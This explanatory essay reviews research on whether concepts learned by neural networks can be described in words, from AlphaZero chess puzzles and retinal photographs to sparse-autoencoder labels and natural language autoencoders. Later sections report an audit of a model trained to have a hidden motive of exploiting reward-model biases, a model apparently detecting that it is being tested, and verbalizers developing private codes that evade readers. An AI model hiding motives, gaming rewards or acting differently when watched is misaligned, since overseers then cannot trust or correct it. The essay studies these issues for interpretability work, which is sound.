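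The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever as it provokes h6" and explained how White could later target the advanced pawn. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move. The grandmaster explained that it kept a black knight off a strong square, protected a pawn and prepared another pawn's advance. The player called that advance, which would expose White's own king, "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the last.

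Schut and colleagues wrote the description of what the two puzzles have in common. They say the concept seems to use tactical opportunities and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This would fit many good plans in ordinary chess, so it would not help a player much in choosing between two sensible moves. They acknowledge that their explanation may not capture the concept fully and that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what its examples share. They also measured how the concept relates to ideas that chess players already have names for, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links do not define the concept.

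With another concept, a grandmaster explained a move well but later failed to apply the idea behind it. The concept involves giving up material for space and better-placed pieces. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move and later explained the plan clearly, saying that White was "not in a hurry" and that Black had no counterplay. In the last phase, the same player considered a similar move in a new position but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material. The preprint concludes that the player had probably not learned the concept, though a single puzzle is weak evidence.

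Nobody asked the grandmasters to describe what they had learned, so this doesn't show that they couldn't. The researchers asked for their thoughts on each puzzle, and the players didn't know which puzzles shared a concept. Finding a shared concept in a dozen unsorted puzzles is much harder than finding one in nine photographs that all activate the same feature. A player who knew the grouping might have written a better description than the researchers did.

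Some of these vectors may also mix several ideas. Schut and colleagues took steps to prevent this, but their test with the AI student shows only that a concept's positions share something useful, which could be more than one idea. In the 2025 version, they add that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like concepts people already have. That may be right, but the study doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that no one has yet seriously tried to describe these concepts.

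### Learning to see a patient's sex in the eye

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, took the opposite approach and tried to put a network's knowledge into words before teaching it to people. Networks can tell from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient is a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists could not do. The researchers tried to find out how men's and women's photographs differ.

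They trained a network on 3,306 photographs and made heatmaps of the areas that influenced its answers. They also made feature visualizations by altering photographs until the network was more confident that they came from a man or a woman. The heatmaps mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Photographs altered to seem more male to the network gained thick, vessel-like tubes and sharper edges around the disc.

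Pictures like these are open to interpretation, so Delavari and colleagues used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 statements that they could check by measurement. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. The five statements were that the area around the disc is darker in men, and that men's vessels are longer in total, have more branches, have more branching points and cover more of the upper outer part of the retina.

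The researchers then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. In each trial, participants saw one man's eye and one woman's and tried to pick the man's. They did 100 trials without feedback, trained for about 15 minutes, and then did another 100. The training was a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, followed by 50 practice trials with feedback.

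| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved by about 14 percentage points. As with the chick sexers' one-page guide, years of experience gave the professionals no advantage once everyone had been told where to look. The higher scores during practice are harder to explain, but perhaps the practice pairs showed the differences more clearly than the test pairs.

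### How much did the words leave out?

AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of a network's performance, can be compared with these participants' scores. It is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's eye a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. The participants did the same task, so an AUC of 0.73 corresponds to 73% in a forced-choice test. The last column below shows the ophthalmologists' 15.9 points above chance divided by each network's points above chance.

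| Network | Training photographs | AUC | Ophthalmologists' share of its margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues, tested on public images | 3,306 | 0.66 | 101% |
| Delavari and colleagues, tested on hospital images | 3,306 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 | 37% |
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 | 34% |

The last two rows are for networks that other groups trained on far more photographs. The test images also differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

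Delavari and colleagues say the similar scores of their participants and their network are consistent with people having absorbed everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But two observers can get the same score by using different cues. The five statements describe differences between eyes, and nobody tested whether the network relies on those differences. The comparison with the larger networks shows that the photographs contain far more information about a patient's sex than the five statements convey. Some of that gap may come from cues that the smaller network never learned, which the researchers could not have found by studying it.

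It is also unclear how much of the participants' improvement came from words. The five differences are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, is 0.30 standard deviations in the 400 photographs used for the final check. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who measured branching points perfectly and used nothing else would score about 58% in the forced-choice test. Someone who measured all five differences perfectly would score about 65% if the differences were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because vessel networks with more branching points usually have more branches too.

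The participants scored 66% by eye, which is surprisingly good if they relied only on the statements. They may have learned something more from the illustrations and the 50 practice trials. Or the differences may have been larger in the test photographs, as they were in the first set of 100. A third group given only the written descriptions and a fourth given only the practice trials would have shown which explanation is right.

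Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had more success by starting with what eye doctors already measure. They recorded about 40 properties of each photograph, such as the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the disc and the colours around it, and used a statistical model to weigh them. The model correctly identified the sex of 77.9% of people in their twenties. Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested many properties on the same data without correcting for chance findings, and that a network might not use any of those properties.

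Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) that the approach has since reached 80.4% in people over 40, but only 63.2% in children with an average age of eight and a half. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision, and a greener colour around the disc. In the 2026 study, the researchers turned the model's output into a score from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and looked for links with illness in 1,653 healthy eyes. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine scores than other women. But when the researchers analysed all the factors together, only sex was reliably related to the score.

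Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4% with a network's 97% and conclude that their measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 97% is the network's AUC (0.97), not the share of people it classified correctly. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% on the usual bell-curve assumptions. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct comparison. Its network was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the collection it had trained on, and 78.6% on photographs from a hospital.

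Properties that people defined therefore come much closer to matching a network's performance than the ophthalmologists' scores suggest. But like the formula for the striped discs, the model is an exact description that nobody can apply by eye, since it combines 42 measurements with precise weights.

People still cannot name some of what the networks detect. Korot and colleagues found that their network did worse when disease affected the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides the sharpest vision, which suggests that the fovea contains a useful sign. But the one foveal difference that Delavari and colleagues proposed, the size of the vessel-free zone around it, was not confirmed in their final check.

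Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, had the same difficulty with networks they trained on retinal images from people with diabetic eye disease. The heatmaps highlighted the central retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, which raised the possibility that the disease develops differently in the two sexes. But heatmaps show only where to look, and the researchers say that the specific features behind the pattern remain unclear. A follow-up study was under way as of January 2026, according to VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026).

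### Naming what an algorithm sees in a face

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan asked members of the public to do that part of the work. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they studied how judges in North Carolina decide whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm that saw only a defendant's police photograph could account for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Race and other demographic details did not explain this result, and neither did facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy someone looks.

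Photographs of two real people differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affect the algorithm's prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a second program to generate realistic faces and alter them gradually until the prediction changed. Participants looked at pairs of these faces, guessed which one the algorithm had rated more likely to be jailed, and learned whether they were right. Then they described the difference in their own words.

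Many participants described one face as tidier or better groomed. The researchers then generated new pairs that differed in other ways, and participants described one face as fuller or heavier. The algorithm predicted that well-groomed or heavy-faced defendants were less likely to go to jail.

Other people then rated photographs of real defendants for these traits, and their ratings were related to both the algorithm's predictions and the judges' decisions. Of the three cases, this comes closest to the test of a describable feature, because the raters had only the words, not the pairs. The two traits did not account for everything the algorithm had learned. A relationship between grooming and jail decisions also does not prove that judges react to grooming, since well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that judges can see but photographs don't show.

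Ludwig and Mullainathan's method may also help people describe other features. Examples of a feature usually differ in many irrelevant ways, and a person has to find what they share. This is much easier with a pair of images that differ only in that feature. Making such pairs requires a program that can change one property and leave the rest alone, which may be harder for chess positions, because moving a single pawn can change the whole game.

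### What examples taught and what words taught

| Case | What people learned from examples | What people put into words | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | How to find more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions | The reasons for individual moves, and a loose account of each concept | What a concept's positions have in common |
| Sex differences in the retina | Possibly some extra skill from illustrations and 50 practice trials | Five measurable differences | Most of the signal that the best networks use |
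| Judges' decisions | How to tell which face the algorithm rated more likely to be jailed | "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" | The rest of the algorithm's prediction |

In the retinal and court cases, people learned something new about concepts they already had. Doctors already knew what a dark area around the optic disc looks like, and everyone knows what "well-groomed" means. They learned that the first is related to a patient's sex and the second to a judge's decision. The chess concepts also draw on familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness or giving up material for space, but AlphaZero combines them in ways that grandmasters found unnatural. Schut and colleagues count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so by their definition a concept can be new even if all its parts have names.

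All three studies also favoured concepts that people could grasp. Schut and colleagues discarded any they could not teach to another network, and taught the rest to some of the best players in the world. Delavari and colleagues could test only differences they had managed to write down, and Ludwig and Mullainathan kept the traits that participants could name. So we can't estimate from these studies how common it is for a network to have a concept that people can't learn or describe.

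The chess concepts are the best candidates for something that people can learn from examples but can't yet describe. The evidence for this is 11 extra puzzles and descriptions that nobody has tried to use. The comparison that vision features still need would help here too. One group of strong players would get only the written description of a concept, another would get only its example positions, and both would solve the same new puzzles.

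## How much of a network's activity survives translation into words?

Language models can write a reasonable description for roughly half to two thirds of another model's features, depending on the test. A newer method describes a model's internal state as a whole, and a second network can rebuild 60% to 80% of the variation in that state from that description alone. Neither result shows how much of the rest is impossible to describe, because descriptions also fail when a feature is a mixture, the examples are unrepresentative or the test is noisy.

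### How a language model labels a feature

Researchers first automated this work for vision networks. In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues presented MILAN, a program that took the image regions that activated a unit and searched for a description that suited those regions much better than it suited images in general. The comparison ruled out labels such as "object", which suit almost anything.

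In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea to a language model, GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4 describe each neuron, then scored the description by the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real activations in new passages. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many of the low scores may have had little to do with language.

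A high score doesn't prove that a description is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from Bills and colleagues that a label may capture something that only accompanies what a neuron responds to. For example, the label "court" might score well for a neuron that responds to legal language, until someone tests it on articles about tennis. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) checked some of the GPT-4 descriptions more strictly by treating each as a claim that the neuron responds to all the text that fits the description and to nothing else. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had high error rates. When the researchers altered the neurons' activity, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the role their descriptions suggested.

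Most researchers now label features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and many check the labels with tests that need less compute, which Paulo and Belrose summarise. In detection, a model reads the label and judges whether a passage activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. Random guessing usually scores 50% on both. Ronge and colleagues note that the labels are based entirely on the text that activates a feature, not on how the feature then affects the model's output.

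### What share of features get a poor label?

Typical scores are moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. When the model predicted that a feature would respond, it was right 85% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the cases where the feature responded. The labels were therefore more often too narrow than too broad.

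To count bad labels directly, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three interpretability researchers sort all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, with the help of a simple classifier. The researchers compared the exemplars for each feature they reviewed with labels from three language models. In about two hours, each gave a final verdict on around 100 features, and the classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

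| Expert | Features judged by hand | Label fits | Label misses a visible pattern | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 51% | 5% | 43% |
| 2 | 85 | 46% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 | 106 | 45% | 9% | 46% |

These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's verdicts with a more careful set of labels for 233 features, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The features the experts judged by hand also weren't a random sample, because the software was designed to show them ambiguous ones.

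The last column is the most relevant to concepts that people can learn but not describe. Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to the autoencoder, saying that the exemplars had nothing in common. But the experts only had to look for a pattern, and nobody tested whether they could predict which new passages would activate the feature. If they could have learned a feature from examples but couldn't describe it, they might well have put it in this column, along with features that really are mixtures.

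An experiment with a language model as the learner gives some idea of how common such features are. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a model 15 unlabeled examples of a feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of those new texts that activated it. A feature with high sensitivity and a low label score is a good candidate for being learnable but not describable, since the model could produce new examples but no useful label. The researchers found such features, but the features seemed easy to interpret on inspection, and the researchers attributed most of the low label scores to noise in the scoring.

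In the same study, 1,347 of 2,061 features, or 65%, had a label that scored at least 0.9. The researchers had started with 10,000 features and dropped those that were rarely active or did not respond to short excerpts. Features that depend on long context may be the hardest to describe, so the share is probably lower across all 10,000.

In a preliminary test, Tian and colleagues also gave the model a feature's automatic label along with its exemplars, and the texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature than texts it wrote from the exemplars alone. They think some labels were too general and imprecise.

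### Why a describable feature can get a bad score

Some features get a bad label because the labeller never saw suitable examples. In one case from *FADE* (2025), the text used for labelling left out line breaks. The labeller therefore saw unrelated sentences for a feature that responds to a new line, and wrote a wrong description even though the feature is easy to put into words.

The autoencoder may also have divided a concept in an odd place. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. The label "words beginning with sta" would be nearly right, and a person could add the exception after comparing the two features, but it is easy to miss when looking at one feature at a time.

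Features are also harder for people to recognize from passages that activate them weakly. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, people picked out the passage that didn't belong 78% of the time when the other passages were those that activated the feature most strongly, compared with 65% overall. They found most features easier to interpret than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did on the same task, so scores from a language model may understate what people can grasp.

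Label scores can also be too high. Among Tian and colleagues' 1,347 features with excellent label scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts that resembled their exemplars. People compared a sample of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original exemplars. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the exemplars, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Neither the labels nor the readers had identified what determined whether these features responded.

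Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features and found that 82.1% shared their exact label with at least one other feature; 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is harmless, because the features came from two models and many layers, each of which may have its own feature for plural nouns. But if two features in the same layer share a label and respond to different passages, the label leaves out the difference between them.

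### Is it enough for a description to produce one strong response?

The results look much better if a description only has to produce a strong response. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used this test on neurons from V1 and V4, two visual areas of the macaque brain. V1 neurons respond mainly to simple properties such as the angle of an edge, while V4 neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The researchers worked with "digital twins", networks trained on recordings from monkeys to predict each neuron's response to any image.

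The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the digital twins and took the 15 that each neuron responded to most strongly. For neurons that are normally active, they also took the 15 that suppressed the response most. A language model wrote detailed captions for these photographs and condensed them into a description of what excites or suppresses the neuron. It then turned each description into 15 prompts for an image generator. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each generated image and kept the version of it with the most extreme predicted response.

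| Neurons and description | Success means | Images from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what excites them | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, what suppresses them | below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, what excites them | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, what suppresses them | below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentiles refer to each neuron's predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs. By this measure, nearly every neuron has a good description of what excites it, but passing this test is much easier than predicting every response, because a description can pass by naming only one of the things that excite the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to any dark, round shape, and 20 of the 100 photographs that excite it most show eyes. If a language model describes the neuron as responding to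 eyes, pictures made from that description will excite it strongly, but the description will fail to predict its response to the other 80 photographs.

The test is also easier because the researchers searched for the best version of each image. V1 neurons are sharply tuned to the angle of an edge, and the image generator could not target a particular angle, so the researchers tried rotations through the full circle. A description of a V1 neuron could therefore pass without giving the right angle, which is one of the most important facts about the neuron and one of the hardest to convey without a number.

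The comparison with random photographs may also be too favourable to the descriptions. A neuron counts as a success if the best image generated from 15 prompts passes the threshold. The chance that at least one of 15 random photographs is in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, even without rotating them. The control figures are far below that, so the control probably allowed fewer attempts per neuron. The descriptions of what excites V4 neurons still clearly contain real information, since 84.4% of the neurons also passed the 99th percentile, which 15 random photographs would do only 14% of the time. For suppression in V1, though, 15 random photographs might do about as well as the descriptions.

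Lad and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak result on suppression. Many different images may fail to match what a V1 neuron prefers, and a single description covers only some of them. Language may be too imprecise to specify fine angles and stripe widths, or current image generators may ignore such details in the prompt. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, so the 43% of neurons that failed may still be describable. They also tested the images only on digital twins and left out neurons that the twins predicted badly, about half of those recorded in V4.

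### Describing a whole activation at once

Labels for separate features can't show how much of a model's activity those features leave out. In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that describes an entire activation vector (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method is built from two adapted copies of the model being studied.

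One copy, the verbalizer, turns the vector into text. It receives fixed instructions that contain a placeholder, and the researchers replace the placeholder's own numbers with the vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, totaling fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The other copy, the reconstructor, estimates the original vector from this text alone. It consists of the model's layers up to the one the vector came from, plus a final step that converts its internal state into the estimate.

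If *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* the reconstructor's guess, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|².

To judge whether a given loss is good, the researchers compare it with the loss they would get by ignoring the text and always guessing the average vector *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²).

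If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and one made from a text with no useful information would score about 0.

Training can't start with plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received a vector in this way and writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would represent internally at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the lists. Claude has not seen the vectors, so its lists are educated guesses, but after this stage the reconstructions already explain 30% to 40% of the variance.

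The two parts then train together without any more guesses from Claude. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones from which the reconstructor can best rebuild that vector. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. For three Claude models, the final fraction was between 0.6 and 0.8.

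### Does the meaning of the text carry the information?

Training rewards the verbalizer for text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not a person can understand it. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. A high fraction therefore doesn't prove that the vector's content is in the plain meaning of the words.

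To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should have destroyed any information the verbalizer had hidden in its choice or order of words, but the fraction fell only slightly. It fell much more when they cut each description to two or three sentences, though that also removes content.

The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. As Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time. This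 is good evidence that the reconstructor responds to what the text means, at least for a prominent theme.

The descriptions are much less reliable about details. They often include false claims about the model's input text, and further training barely changes how often they do. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words were more reliable. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking single claims.

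Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked at this more closely in a verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. The reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructions depended on those words. Yet replacing a single specific claim with a false one made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The true share of claims that matter is higher, because this method often misses them, but the reconstructor still seems to depend mainly on the gist. Probes trained on the same activations also recovered specific facts much less well than the general topic, so many of the details may not have been in the activation.

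*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests separately whether a description identifies its vector and whether the reconstruction depends on the truth of individual claims. In all 320 comparisons, the verbalizer's description of a vector led to a better reconstruction than a description of some other vector. But it led to a better reconstruction than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this is not reliably better than guessing. The original descriptions may also have contained false claims, which would make the difference harder to detect. Rewriting the descriptions with an unrelated model did little harm to the reconstructions, so the two parts of this autoencoder had not developed a private code.

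However, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed such a code in all five standard training runs in a small artificial setting where the correct description was always known. The verbalizer used false wording that its own reconstructor had learned to decode, but this wording helped an independently trained reconstructor much less.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes that activation truthfully. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point in 1966. If a party guest asks about "the man drinking a martini", the others can often tell whom the guest means even if the man is drinking water. The reconstructor can likewise find the right vector from a partly false description, as long as the false parts don't lead it to a different vector.

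Better training can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. But when they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

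### What the descriptions add to an audit

Descriptions with false details can still give investigators useful ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned about supposed biases in the system that scores answers during training, and it exploited them, for example by putting chocolate into recipes. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases.

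According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read the descriptions found the model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to its training data. Agents that couldn't read the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The result also depended on which layer was described. Descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them. The hidden motive was easy to put into words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for concepts that are hard to describe.

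The descriptions also indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they altered the model's activity directly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but point out that they might only encode how artificial a prompt looks. The verbalizer could then describe a recognisable prompt format as a belief about being tested. Both explanations predict the same experimental results, so the results don't confirm the verbalizer's interpretation.

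### What is in the missing 20% to 40%?

Unexplained variance measures how much of the variation in a network's activity a text fails to capture. This can differ greatly from the share of the model's concepts that can't be put into words, because some concepts account for far more variation than others. Suppose that a vector encodes 100 concepts, of which ten account for 70% of the variation and the other 90 for 30%. A text that conveys the ten big concepts perfectly and omits the other 90 will score 0.70. So will a text that mentions all 100 but gives their strengths so loosely that 30% of the variation in each is lost.

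Rare concepts hardly affect the fraction of variation that survives translation. If a concept appears in one activation in 100,000 and accounts for half of the variation in a typical activation where it appears, losing it completely lowers the fraction by about 0.000005. The translation could lose many such concepts without visibly changing the fraction.

Some of the unexplained variation may not correspond to concepts. It could be noise, or differences in strength too fine to mention in a short text. The sparse autoencoders that Colin and colleagues trained on vision networks used thousands of numerical directions instead of words, and still missed 10% to 29% of the variation. The two studies used different networks, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but translation into words is clearly not the only way to lose information.

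Training also stopped before the score had levelled off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount to the fraction of variation explained. An autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. Some of the variation that was unexplained at the start of that run could therefore be described, and more training or a longer text would probably have captured some of what was left at the end.

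A higher fraction doesn't always mean a more informative description, though. Bazzani and Mossing tested what a reader could learn from the text at different stages of training. Scores on all their tests rose at first, but two then fell while reconstruction continued to improve. One was about when a book was written, and the other was about the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem, both of which a person could easily have put into words. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer dropped this information to make room for details more useful to the reconstructor.

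They give two other reasons something might be missing from a description. The activation may never have contained it, which could explain why the verbalizer stopped getting better at revealing the age of a blog's author after the first fifth of training. Or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. This seemed to be the case with a secret word that researchers had trained a model to conceal, because the word turned up more and more often for most of the verbalizer's training.

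Researchers could estimate how much information is lost by using words if they trained a second autoencoder whose bottleneck is a code with the same capacity as the text but no need to be readable. If the code explained 90% of the variance and the text explained 70%, about 20 points would come from the requirement to write readable language, or from the difficulty of learning to do so. Some of that difference might be fine numerical detail, so its size would not show how many concepts were lost.

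A verbalizer may still be unable to describe some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it, and a verbalizer built from a copy of the model might have the same limitation. They don't know how common this is. The fraction of variance explained would not reveal the limitation, because a trigger that is almost never present contributes almost nothing to the variance.

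## Can new words, or the model's own account, supply the missing description?

A new word lets people and models refer to a concept but doesn't describe it. Models can describe some of what they have learned from examples, and the best of them do this far better than GPT-3 did. But researchers have so far mostly tested this on concepts that people could already name.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people and others only to machines, and even those that look shared, such as whether a text is positive or negative, probably differ in detail. Understanding a machine is then partly a problem of communication, and they argue that people and machines need new words for the concepts they don't share.

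According to the paper, a successful word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table, because it would hardly ever apply. "Thing" applies to almost everything, so a listener learns very little from it. Explanations of a network can fail in the same two ways. A list of all its calculations is too detailed, while the statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too broad to help anyone predict or control the program. The paper gives no way to measure the right level in advance. People find out whether a word like "doomscroll" or "vibe" is useful by seeing whether it stays in use.

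A new word can also stop a familiar one from misleading people. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked how positive a text was and named it the "sentiment neuron". Readers of that label will expect the neuron's activity to match a person's judgment of the text. An unfamiliar name would remind them to check whether it does.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may exist for any concept, so their argument is more about convenience than about the limits of language. But they doubt that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models grow, because a model with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. The paper has no measurements to support this prediction.

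### Teaching a model a new word

A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a vector before doing anything else with it. In neologism learning, researchers add a made-up word to the vocabulary and freeze every other number in the model. The new word's vector *e* starts as a copy of the vector for an ordinary, unrelated word. The researchers then add a request such as "Give me a ~ answer" to many questions, with the new word in place of "~", and adjust the vector to

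minimise over *e*: average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻),

where *x* is the question with the request, *y*⁺ an answer that shows the concept, and *y*⁻ the model's usual answer. The loss *L* falls as *y*⁺ becomes more probable, both in itself and compared with *y*⁻. Without the new word in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before.

Next, the researchers ask the model what the word means. They put its description in place of the word and measure

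share of gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score).

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this for seven concepts with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They asked it for synonyms of each new word and also asked it twelve open questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers to the questions into one long description.

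| Concept in the training answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked about 90% as well as the words themselves. The clear failure was the frequent use of "like", which is easy for a person to describe. The researchers suspect that even its 32% may not reflect a real description, because Gemma used "like" often in its answers and Gemini may have inferred the concept from them. This could also have raised the scores for other concepts. If Gemma answers questions about the word for "short" in very few words, Gemini can infer the concept without a description.

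All seven concepts also already had names, since the researchers made the training answers by asking a model for short answers, flattering answers and so on. A harder concept was answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Prompting with a new word for this concept produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompting with five examples. People can state this concept in a sentence but, as with the formula for the striped discs, could not apply it by eye.

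### Synonyms that work only on machines

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the word had looked like a mistake. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, adds that explicitly requesting a single sentence doesn't produce the same clipped tone. "Lack" may therefore capture something about the training answers that the obvious description misses.

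Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers. These words pass the substitution test because a model reads them, as with natural language autoencoders. A person who read "lack" would not predict short answers, so a description can pass this test and still be useless to an overseer.

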